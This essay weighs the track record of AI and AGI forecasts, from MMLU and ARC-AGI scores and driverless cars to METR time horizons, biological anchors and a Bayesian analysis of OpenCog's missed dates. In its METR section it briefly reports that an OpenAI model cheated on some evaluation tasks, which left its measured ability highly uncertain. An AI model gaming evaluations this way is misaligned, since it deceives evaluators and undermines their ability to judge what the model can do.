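By 2021, forecasters were underestimating how quickly AI would improve on some standard tests. One was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters expected the best score to rise from 44 percent to 57.1 percent by June 2022, but it reached 67.5 percent. Because they predicted a score for a fixed date, calculating the error factor means assuming how the score rose. If it rose steadily, it passed 57.1 percent a little over halfway through the period, for an error factor of about 0.56. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best model's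 score of 50.3 percent was also far above what forecasters had thought likely. AI researchers had underestimated the progress even more than the forecasters had.

The ARC-AGI tests show how quickly AI can now master a new kind of problem. Their puzzles are ones that most people find manageable and that a system can't solve by remembering its training data. The original test appeared in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 percent on it about five years later, in December 2024. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released the third version, ARC-AGI-3, in which the player must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. People could solve all of them, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent.

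It did so on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November 2026. A prediction of a perfect score by the end of the year would therefore be right for the adapted setup but, as of early December, wrong for the standard one. The result came quickly, but we can't calculate an error factor for it because the foundation did not publish an expected date when it released the test.

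### Driverless cars

Chris Urmson seems to have been first far too optimistic about driverless cars and then far too pessimistic. He led the Google project that became Waymo, and later ran Aurora, another self-driving company. In 2015 he hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son would not need a driver's license. In 2019 he said that they would spread slowly, "over the next 30 to 50 years". By November 2026, according to Fortune, Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week.

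His hope for 2020 was clearly too optimistic. Most young people who want to travel by car still need a license, so the hope's open error factor is about 2.3. His later remark was more accurate than it seems. After the roboticist Rodney Brooks discussed it in a blog post, *AGI Has Been Delayed*, a reader replied with fuller quotations from Urmson's interviews, which showed that Urmson had expected small deployments within five years, followed by a gradual spread over 30 to 50. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, well within the five years. The spread isn't due to finish until 2049 at the earliest. Waymo's half a million rides a week are compatible with that timeline, and so is California's decision in November 2026 to bar Waymo's cars from freeways after several of them had entered a construction closure.

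If anything, Urmson was still too optimistic in 2019. In another interview that year, he said he expected tens of thousands of driverless vehicles on the road within five years, but by 2024 there were far fewer. He was therefore too optimistic twice, and his long estimate looked wrong only because people quoted half of it.

Brooks was right about the short term. When Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million cars capable of driving themselves in 2020, Brooks predicted that there would be no truly driverless Tesla taxis at the end of that year, and there were none. Brooks also argued that a system with human-level abilities should be able to drive, so if cars that can drive anywhere are 30 to 50 years away, AGI must be at least as far off.

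The argument is valid if AGI has to include driving. If AGI means only the ability to do people's intellectual work, it could arrive before a car that can handle every road. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that California took Waymo's cars off its freeways, so machines can acquire abilities in a quite different order from people.

### Current dates for AGI

Some forecasts of AGI may also turn out to have been too late. Brooks describes a survey in Martin Ford's 2018 book in which 18 people expected AGI around 2099 on average. Brooks had said 2200. If the September 2026 announcements that AGI had arrived are correct, the error factor is about 0.1 for the average forecast and about 0.04 for Brooks's. If they are wrong, neither forecast can be scored yet.

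Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has kept to almost the same date for at least 15 years. In a 2011 interview he gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2018, a 50 percent chance by 2028 and a 90 percent chance by 2050, assuming no global disaster prevented it. In October 2023 he still gave it a 50 percent chance by 2028. The open error factor of his median is now 0.9. Because he gave probabilities, unlike Goertzel, readers can see that an arrival in 2035 would be only a modest miss.

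By keeping his median estimate at 2028, Legg implied that progress had been faster than he expected in 2011. A lognormal distribution with a median of 17 years and a spread of about 0.67 fits his three original dates well, and it gives AGI about a 31 percent chance of arriving by October 2023. Once that date had passed without AGI, the median should have moved to about 2034 if he had learned nothing else.

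Other forecasters have changed their dates abruptly. In the 2022 edition of the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later, after ChatGPT's release, that date was 2047, 13 years earlier. Yet for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys, the expected dates became only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them became later.

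Individuals still disagree by a decade or more. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. In a debate Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

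Forecasters disagree less than their dates suggest, because matching experts and automating all work are different milestones. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2047 when respondents were asked about automating every task and 2116 when they were asked about automating every occupation. Forecasters' records can't settle who is more likely to be right, either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI, which makes it hard to know how much confidence any of them deserves.

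### Why recent dates have held up better

Vague definitions explain some of the recent success. OpenAI could announce its intern on time partly because it had never said how much help an intern could have. But vague definitions can't explain the results in mathematics, where a proof is either correct or not.

Funding is another difference. OpenAI has outlined plans for data centers that would cost about $1.4 trillion over their lifetime, 56,000 times the $25 million that Goertzel wanted for five years of work on OpenCog. OpenAI's researchers did not have to wait for a donor. But the Fifth Generation and the Human Brain Project also had large budgets, and neither reached its original goal.

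OpenAI's date was also less than a year away, which left less time for anything to go wrong. But a near date isn't enough by itself to make an estimate reliable, because the students who expected to finish their schoolwork within a week took nearly twice as long as they had predicted.

How easily developers can check the results may matter more, since the tasks that came earliest are the easiest to check. According to The Transcript Desk, Pachocki told his interviewer that mathematics had guided OpenAI's work on reasoning because it is easy to tell whether a model has solved a problem, and problems can be as difficult as one likes. Developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers and measure its progress each month. They can't as easily test a car in every unusual situation on the road, or wire thousands of houses to find out which wiring causes fires.

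OpenAI also started from a method that already worked. In the spring of 2026 Pachocki said of the intern, "I think we have the pieces", and added that the company mostly had to put them together. Goertzel believed much the same about CogPrime in 2010. But OpenAI was already using its agents for most of its programming, so its researchers could see what the system did well, where it failed and how quickly it was improving. Goertzel expected CogPrime's intelligence to appear only when most of its parts worked together, so he had much less evidence for estimating how long the rest would take.

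## Whether reaching milestones shows progress towards AGI

Milestones make a schedule useful only if reaching one means the goal is closer. A crew that has built half the spans of a bridge has usually done about half the work. AGI researchers have nothing so simple to count, and several, including Goertzel, have argued that a project's early results are poor evidence of how far it has come. If they are right, a team could reach every milestone on time without getting closer to AGI, or miss most of them while making good progress. Some forecasters extrapolate measured trends in AI ability or computing power instead of using project plans.

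### Parts that work only together

Goertzel's argument depends on cognitive synergy between the parts of a design. A reasoning program such as PLN can draw so many conclusions from a large memory that it needs other processes to direct it to the useful ones. Without the attention system, it may handle only small problems, however well its programmers wrote it.

He has argued that this makes partial progress hard to evaluate. A system that lacks a few essential parts may do much worse than the complete one, so its results understate how much of the work is done. Intermediate tests don't help much, because for almost any particular test a programmer can write a narrow program that beats a half-built AGI, and a team that needs a good score will be tempted to write one.

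The size of the effect depends on how the parts combine. Suppose a design has ten parts and its ability is proportional to the number of pairs that can cooperate. Ten parts form 45 pairs, but four parts form only six, so a system with four parts would have about 13 percent of its final ability. With seven parts it would have about 47 percent. A system that needs all ten parts to do anything useful would show no results until the end. In either case, someone who expected results in proportion to the work would underestimate how much of the work was done.

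But the same argument could be used to defend a design that will never work. A wrong design would also produce little when it was 40 percent complete, and its supporters could always blame the missing parts. A funder would have to pay for nearly the whole system to find out that the design was wrong.

This objection is decisive if the system works only once every part is in place. But if pairs of parts help each other, a team can check that early. PLN combined with the attention system should solve problems that PLN can't solve alone, or solve the ones it can with much less computing, and adding evolutionary learning should improve the results again. If the combinations brought no gain, that would count against the design even with most of its parts missing. So cognitive synergy is a good reason to test cooperation between parts before testing for childlike intelligence, but it doesn't justify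 skipping early tests.

### Early success on the wrong path

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected more generally to what he called the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that an early success lies on a continuous path to the goal, so that more steps of the same kind will get there. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey does get closer to the moon, but it can't reach it by climbing.

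Some first steps do lead to the goal. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted 12 seconds, and 16 years later two pilots flew across the Atlantic in an aircraft that worked on the same principles. By contrast, the methods of the MIT robot that copied a structure of blocks in 1970 contributed little to the programs that recognized everyday objects around 2012, which were neural networks trained on photographs. To tell the two cases apart, researchers can check whether a method keeps working as the problem grows.

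Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who debated Goertzel on an AGI mailing list, expected Novamente to fail when it grew because of what he called the "complex systems problem". Designers can predict a small system's behavior from how each part works, but as the system grows, subtle interactions between distant parts begin to dominate, and the designers can no longer predict what it will do. He gave the example of a reasoning engine. Its rules ensure that each inference is sound, but a separate control mechanism chooses which inferences to make. That mechanism determines how intelligent the system is, and a demonstration with a few hundred facts hardly tests it.

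Goertzel later described the remaining research as a set of problems the size of doctoral theses. Loosemore had already rejected that idea, writing that it would not be enough to "throw a Ph.D. at each one separately", because the problems had a common cause. Both thought that interactions within a large system would determine what it could do, but Goertzel expected them to help and Loosemore expected them to cause trouble. A small demonstration therefore could not have settled the matter for either of them.

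Mark Waser, another member of the list, had read the detailed Novamente design and firmly believed that someone could build an AGI on top of it, but he complained of huge "a miracle happens here" holes. He thought Novamente was very good at discovering patterns in large amounts of data, but that its designers had not yet worked out how it would do other things, such as reason by analogy. He also wanted the team to work much sooner on ways of dividing knowledge into self-contained modules. He expected the work in a virtual world to be either incredibly useful or "a rather large bust", because it required a kind of learning that Novamente had not specialized in.

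If Waser was right, reaching a milestone in pattern discovery would have shown that the team was getting better at what its system already did well, not that it was filling the holes in the design. Nobody could have said what percentage of the design was complete, because nobody knew how much work the holes would take. Waser added that Novamente looked so promising partly because so much of it was undecided that it could "be stretched to fit many things". This flexibility helps a researcher but makes the design harder to test.

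### A map without routes

In October 2009, AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee to agree on milestones that different projects could share. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), whose 12 authors included Goertzel, described the result. A technology roadmap usually shows one line of milestones from a known starting point to a desired result, but the group found that AGI had neither an agreed starting point nor target. They decided to follow human development from birth to adulthood, using the stages of childhood described by the psychologist Jean Piaget and the more social theory of Lev Vygotsky.

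They placed seven test scenarios on this map, including one in which a robot walks into an unfamiliar house and makes coffee. They ordered the scenarios by the level of human development each one required, but gave no dates or specific routes between them. OpenCog's own roadmap did have dated stages.

Adams and colleagues, who included Goertzel, were more cautious about milestones than many people who announce them. They repeated John Laird and Robert Wray's warning that a system which meets some requirements for general intelligence may not extend to the others while keeping the abilities it has. This is close to Dreyfus's objection. They also warned that unless a team specifies the system, the task and the environment, it may produce a convincing demonstration that others can't repeat or compare with their own work. An "AGI Sputnik" could have this weakness and still impress donors.

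AI has not followed the order of child development. In Piaget's account, children learn to reach, grasp and crawl in their first two years and to reason about hypothetical cases in adolescence. AI was solving famous problems in mathematics before it could drive on every road. Anyone who used the developmental order as a schedule would have wrongly expected machines to have a toddler's abilities before they could do advanced mathematics.

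Experts had already disagreed about the order before the workshop. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* surveyed 21 of them at the 2009 AGI conference about when AI would pass the Turing test, solve problems as well as a third-grade pupil, do Nobel-quality science and surpass human intelligence. They agreed that superhuman intelligence would come last or at the same time as another milestone, but disagreed about the order of the other three.

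Computers began to converse fluently around 2022, about four years before AI proved famous conjectures. Conversation probably came first because language models learn from text that people wrote, so they pick up a human manner early and without separate work. Two respondents had expected the opposite order. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because to pass the test a machine would have to hide its mental superiority. The other said that such a machine would need all the intelligence of a Nobel-level scientist and would also have to fake human irrationality and emotion.

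A third respondent noted that a program might pass a third-grade exam through advances in language processing without being as intelligent as a third-grader. Later developments have supported this. People usually choose milestones that a person would need intelligence to reach, but a machine may reach them another way.

### How METR measures AI ability

Some researchers avoid choosing a sequence of milestones by measuring how AI performance changes over time. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the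 agent's chance of success to the task's length. The agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent.

The curve has the form *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 1, the agent should succeed at 80 percent of two-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

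*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates showed faster growth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) calculated separate doubling times for 2024 and for 2025 up to August. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* reported growth of about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

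| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| Greenblatt | January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Early 2026, revised tasks | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

Forecasts differ greatly depending on which row is used. In February 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. A month of human work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings longer. AI would reach that length in about 27 months at the oldest rate in the table and about 14 months at the newest.

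In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the longest measured horizon would grow from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. Within weeks, the result for Opus 4.6 persuaded her that her forecast was much too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She now guessed more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

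Time horizons were already difficult to measure. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the data were compatible with anything from almost no improvement on the previous best model to a thirteenfold jump. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it acknowledged that few of them were hard enough for the newest models. In May it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people that long.

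In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out, and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. At a doubling time of four months, the gap between the lowest and the highest equals about a year and a half of progress.

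METR published another update on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that requires judgment. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

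### What task length leaves open

An error in the horizon matters less to a forecast than an error in its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3. That is only 1.2 doublings, so it would shift a predicted date by five to eight months.

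Critics have found much larger gaps between METR's tasks and ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored automatically, whereas most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge of what came before. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the horizons implied by a general index of AI ability with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent success, the implied horizons were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google.

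A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If performance on real work and on the tests improved at the same rate, AI would manage real tasks of any given length 20 months after it managed test tasks of that length, or about three years after at the slower doubling time. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend. If that continues, the delay will keep growing and the trend will predict any date poorly.

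METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at another company, Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion. If the conclusion is right, a trend fitted to past years will give dates that are too late.

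Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a measure of AI ability on which each extra unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. Without one, "exponential progress" may describe the measure more than the ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar problem in METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

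Nobody knows what time horizon would amount to AGI, or whether any would. Cotra points out that people can split a month-long software project into smaller tasks, so an AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size by dividing the work among copies of itself. She doubts that this would work completely, since dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months. If it did work, AGI may be only a few doublings of the time horizon away. But if AGI also requires the judgment that models lacked in METR's newer tests, models may complete longer software tasks without getting closer to AGI.

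### A date from computing power

Cotra had earlier made the most detailed forecast of AGI's arrival that wasn't based on a design. Her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, was about "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As *Biological Anchors* summarizes it, she gave such AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

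She first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system. Since nobody knew, she took a weighted average of several estimates based on biology, including the computation that a human brain performs and the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution. She then estimated how quickly developers would gain "effective compute", which grows as they spend more, chips get cheaper and better algorithms need less computation for the same result. Transformative AI becomes feasible when effective compute reaches the amount needed for training.

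If the requirement is *G* times the present supply and the supply grows *g*-fold each year, the wait is log *G* / log *g* years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude, so *G* is about a trillion. Cotra's assumptions gave growth of about 3.6 times a year, but actual growth was about 10.7 times a year. In this simplified version of her model, using the actual rate shortens the wait from 22 years to 12.

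Most of the error came from the estimate of how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra had assumed they would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 3 times. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. She chose a lower figure because she expected slower progress on a broader task. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this part than on any other. When the forecaster John Crox put the newer figures into an updated version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

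Yudkowsky (2021) objected to the whole approach in a dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how quickly people learn about intelligence and algorithms, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot a steady trend in computing power, but the growth of knowledge is much harder to measure, and they know almost nothing about how much computing power AGI requires. Ignorance of any one of the three is enough to ruin the forecast, so a hardware trend can't predict when people will build AGI if nobody has invented the design yet.

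Yudkowsky's historical example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book, in Yudkowsky's account, projected AGI for about 2010, when supercomputers would match the brain. Supercomputers reached the speed Moravec had specified in 2008, two years early, but AGI didn't follow. Some readers thought Yudkowsky had misread the book. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo reported that Moravec had expected personal computers to match the brain in 40 years and machines to surpass people in every important way within 50. Those dates are 2028 and 2038, so Moravec's forecast hasn't failed yet.

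Another reader, Carl Shulman, defended the emphasis on computing power because it had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. Paul Christiano added a comparison from chess. Modern algorithms would have let someone win the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, but modern hardware made that power more than a thousand times cheaper, so hardware mattered more by the 1995 standard. Software mattered far more by the 2015 standard, because no practical amount of hardware would have brought the old algorithms up to that level. In hindsight, this helps to explain Cotra's error, since she had measured algorithms against a 2012 standard when the progress that counted was at the frontier.

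Yudkowsky was right about the forecast's weak point, since its largest error was in the growth of knowledge. He also expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, partly because people might discover a new approach that her model couldn't represent. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this hadn't happened by 2026, and progress had mostly followed measurable trends. Replacing a few bad numbers was enough to bring the model close to current expectations, which suggests the method had some value. However, 2030 is itself a forecast, and matching current expectations doesn't show that it is correct.

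### Trends and plans since 2020

Cotra's forecast and Goertzel's estimate for Hyperon both date from 2020, so a rough comparison is possible. If AGI arrives in 2030, Cotra's median of 32 years would be too long by a factor of about 3.2, and Goertzel's five to seven years would be too short by a factor of 1.4 to 2.0. Judged only by the date, Goertzel's estimate would be more accurate.

But his estimate was for AGI built from his own design. If a language model becomes AGI in 2030 while Hyperon remains unfinished, his estimate will look accurate even though his plan didn't work. Cotra was wrong about the date but largely right about how AI would advance. She expected developers to spend far more on computing and to get far more capable systems as a result, and they did. Most respondents to the 2009 survey had doubted that even $100 billion a year would bring a large payoff, because they expected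 AGI to depend on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable researchers.

Goertzel had said that what will happen is easier to predict than when. Cotra's forecast fits that claim better than his own work does, because she needed to know only what drives progress in the field, while he also needed to be right about one particular design. Her method could not have shown whether CogPrime would work, because computing power grows at the same rate whether a design is good or bad.

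Judging by OpenAI's research intern, a plan can be a good guide when it is based on a trend in the project's own results. So far, developers have been able to predict many of the test scores of larger language models from smaller ones, despite Loosemore's problem. Goertzel's 2020 estimate wasn't based on a comparable record. His team could start one by testing Hyperon on the same tasks each time they add a component or more computing power, and publishing the scores whether or not they improve.

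## What a missed date says about the design

Premise (2) of Goertzel's argument is that a wrong schedule estimate does not show that the design is wrong. An OpenCog developer working on the project in Hong Kong defended a version of this premise in an online discussion soon after Goertzel published his 2010 budget. A critic had called it a very extraordinary claim that anyone could develop an AGI within a decade. The developer answered that the evidence concerned two separate claims: that the design would produce an AGI once fully built and tested, and that a team could build and test it within a decade.

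The developer supported the design with papers and talks that combined intuitive arguments, mathematics and experimental results, but admitted that they did not amount to a proof. The developer defended the estimate of a decade by arguing that the design needed no major new idea and could run on existing computers. The developer accepted that the work might take years longer than intended, or even years less, but thought it unlikely to take more than about 20 years with adequate funding.

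The critic also thought programmers' methods were so brittle that even someone with the right general idea would be like a person building an airplane with Neolithic tools, and doubted that OpenCog's team had the right idea. Another participant replied that people understand airplanes and Neolithic tools, but nobody understood AGI well enough to know which tools it required. A third put the chance of success within the decade at about 12 percent, which would be ambitious but not extraordinary. If a working design had an even chance of being ready in ten years, that figure implies a 24 percent chance that the design worked.

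The design and the schedule can at first be judged separately, because a paper about memory or reasoning is no evidence of how fast programmers work. But they become linked as time passes, because a funded team will probably succeed within 20 years or so if the design works, and never will if it doesn't. Each funded year without an AGI is therefore slight evidence that the design is wrong.

### How far confidence should fall

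Let *p* be the chance, before the work begins, that the design works, and let *S*(*t*) be the chance that a working design would still be unfinished at time *t*. A design that doesn't work will certainly not have produced an AGI by then. According to Bayes's theorem, the chance that the design works, after *t* years without success, is

*pS*(*t*) / (*pS*(*t*) + 1 − *p*).

The same rule is easier to remember in terms of odds, which one multiplies by *S*(*t*). If someone gives a design even odds of working, and nine-tenths of working designs would have been finished by now, the odds fall to 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9 percent.

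The table starts from *p* = 0.5 and uses the lognormal model of project durations, with the same three spreads as before.

| Time passed without success | Spread 0.5 | Spread 1.0 | Spread 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median duration | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 times the median | 8% | 20% | 24% |
| 5 times | 0.06% | 5% | 12% |
| 10 times | Almost 0 | 1% | 6% |

A missed date is always some evidence against the design, though it is weaker evidence the less one trusts the schedule. Someone who had very little faith in the schedule and began with 50 percent confidence in the design should be down to about 12 percent once five times the median estimate has passed without success. So (2) is true if it means only that a missed date doesn't refute a design, but not if it means that the date is irrelevant.

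Goertzel's rule, to carry on at a factor of 5 and reconsider at 10, suits a researcher who is very sure of the design and very unsure of the time. Someone who began 90 percent sure of the design, with a spread of 1.5, would still be 56 percent sure at five times the median but only 36 percent sure at ten. With a spread of 1.0, the same person would be down to 33 percent at five times the median and should have reconsidered earlier.

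OpenCog's developer was less uncertain about the timing. If ten years was the median and "unlikely" meant a one-in-ten chance of taking more than 20, the spread was only about 0.54. Twenty funded years without success would then lower the probability that the design is right from 50 percent to 9 percent. A confident schedule may help attract money, but it also makes a delay stronger evidence against the design.

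### Lost letters and late projects

The psychologists Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) worked out the same arithmetic for everyday searches in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. In one of their problems, a person looks for a letter that has an 80 percent chance of being in a desk. The desk has eight drawers, and if the letter is there, it is equally likely to be in any of them. *S* is the share of the drawers that the person hasn't opened. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67 percent, and after seven it is 33 percent.

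Meanwhile, the chance of finding the letter in the next drawer rises from 10 percent at the start to 17 percent after four empty drawers and 33 percent after seven. Falk and colleagues call the two quantities long-term and short-term hope. A person can reasonably become less confident that the letter is in the desk and more hopeful about the next drawer.

People on a late project may have both feelings too, but a project has no last drawer. Suppose a design has an even chance of working and, if it works, would take a median of ten years, with a spread of 0.5. The chance of success in the coming year rises to about 5 percent after eight years, then falls to 1.3 percent after 20 years without success. The team is right to feel closer than ever for a while, but later that feeling is misleading.

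Falk and colleagues also discuss a Sherlock Holmes story in which the detective is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. If *p* is 1, the formula gives 1 however many busts turn out to be empty. Holmes found his pearl in the last bust, but a researcher who starts out equally certain of a design can't learn anything about it from a delay. Goertzel has not claimed such certainty, and in *what would it take to move rapidly* he allowed that he could be wrong or deluding himself, though he didn't think so.

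### When the money doesn't come

If an estimate assumes funding, *S* should depend on how much work a team has done, and calendar time may be a poor measure of that. Goertzel's 2010 budget for an AGI toddler was 33 people for five years, or 165 person-years. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenCog and its successor have since had the equivalent of five full-time people. By December 2026 they would have done about 81 person-years of work, roughly half the budgeted amount.

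With a spread of 1.0, half the median effort without success would lower the probability that the design is right only from 50 percent to 43 percent. If effort were measured in calendar years, 16 years would have passed on a five-year job, and the probability would fall to 11 percent. The assumption about funding affects the result more than any reasonable choice of spread.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a project had enough money. Suppose there is an even chance that it did, and that a project without enough would never finish. Then *S* can't fall below one-half however long the delay lasts, and someone who started with even odds that the design is right can't drop below 33 percent because of the delay. Even an honestly stated funding condition can therefore limit how much missed dates count against a design. Published accounts of money and staff are part of the evidence about the design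 because outsiders need them to judge how much weight to give a delay.

The lack of money is only weak evidence against Goertzel's design. It would be stronger evidence if well-informed funders had studied the design and turned it down. In Goertzel's account, potential funders were more likely to ask an AI expert at a local university, who would tell them that human-level AI was centuries away. That advice would have discouraged them from funding any AGI design, good or bad.

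A team also knows how much of its planned code exists, which the formula leaves out. If most of the code doesn't exist, nobody should expect an AGI yet, whether the design is right or wrong. This is the best defense of (2). It is also why the developer's wording was careful, since a team can implement and test a wrong design on time, and the test will then show that it is wrong. But the defense only works if the list of parts stays much the same. If a team keeps discovering that it needs something new, the delay is evidence that it didn't know what had to be done.

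### The bomb and the gravitational waves

The idea for the atomic bomb was sound, but the bomb came later than expected. Britain's MAUD Committee (1941), a group of scientists studying whether uranium could make a weapon, proposed firing together two pieces of uranium-235, each too small to explode by itself. The committee expected the material for the first bomb by the end of 1943 unless a major unforeseen difficulty arose. Its draft report reached Washington in July 1941 and helped the American effort start making better progress, according to *The MAUD Report*, a history from the US Department of Energy's OSTI. Counted from that month, the first bombs took about four years instead of two and a half, or 1.6 times as long.

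The committee made larger errors on other points. It thought that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 140 pounds of enriched uranium and exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons. The committee also recommended separating the uranium by gaseous diffusion, in which a uranium gas passes through very fine gauze. It dismissed several other methods of making bomb material, including plutonium production, which supplied the Nagasaki bomb, and electromagnetic separation, which did the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb.

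So the committee was right about the principle and partly wrong about how to carry it out. The Americans could afford to develop several methods at once, including ones the committee had rejected. A poorer project that followed only the recommended route might have finished much later, even though the basic idea was right.

Like Goertzel, the committee faced the problem that a partial system would do very little. A piece of uranium below the critical size doesn't explode at all, so nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, which the committee called an "outstanding difficulty." But the members had other good evidence. They could estimate the critical size from physics, they had done experiments on separating uranium, and they planned to test a 20-stage model before spending very large sums. They also wrote that they had begun with more skepticism than belief. If such evidence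 made an observer 90 percent sure of the design, the observer would still be 61 percent sure after a delay of 1.6 times the median, even with a spread of only 0.5.

Later American estimates were much more accurate. At the end of 1944, the project's head, General Leslie Groves, wrote that hopes of an implosion bomb by late spring had been "dissipated by scientific difficulties" (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). An implosion bomb uses explosives to squeeze its core. Groves now expected enough material for a test in early July 1945, and a gun-type bomb, the kind the British had proposed, around 1 August. The test took place on 16 July, and American forces dropped the gun-type bomb on 6 August. The scientific difficulties had delayed the implosion bomb by weeks or months, but they did not mean that implosion was a mistake.

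The detection of gravitational waves, ripples in space and time that Einstein's theory predicts, came later still. The Wire's *Scientists Claim Sensational Detection of Gravitational Waves* (2016) reports that in May 1981 the physicist Kip Thorne bet a case of red wine that at least two groups would detect them before 2000. The twin detectors of LIGO, the American observatory that Thorne had helped to design, made the first detection in September 2015, after 1.8 times as long as he had allowed. Lack of money is a weaker excuse here than for OpenCog, because the National Science Foundation had supported the work since 1979, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2025).

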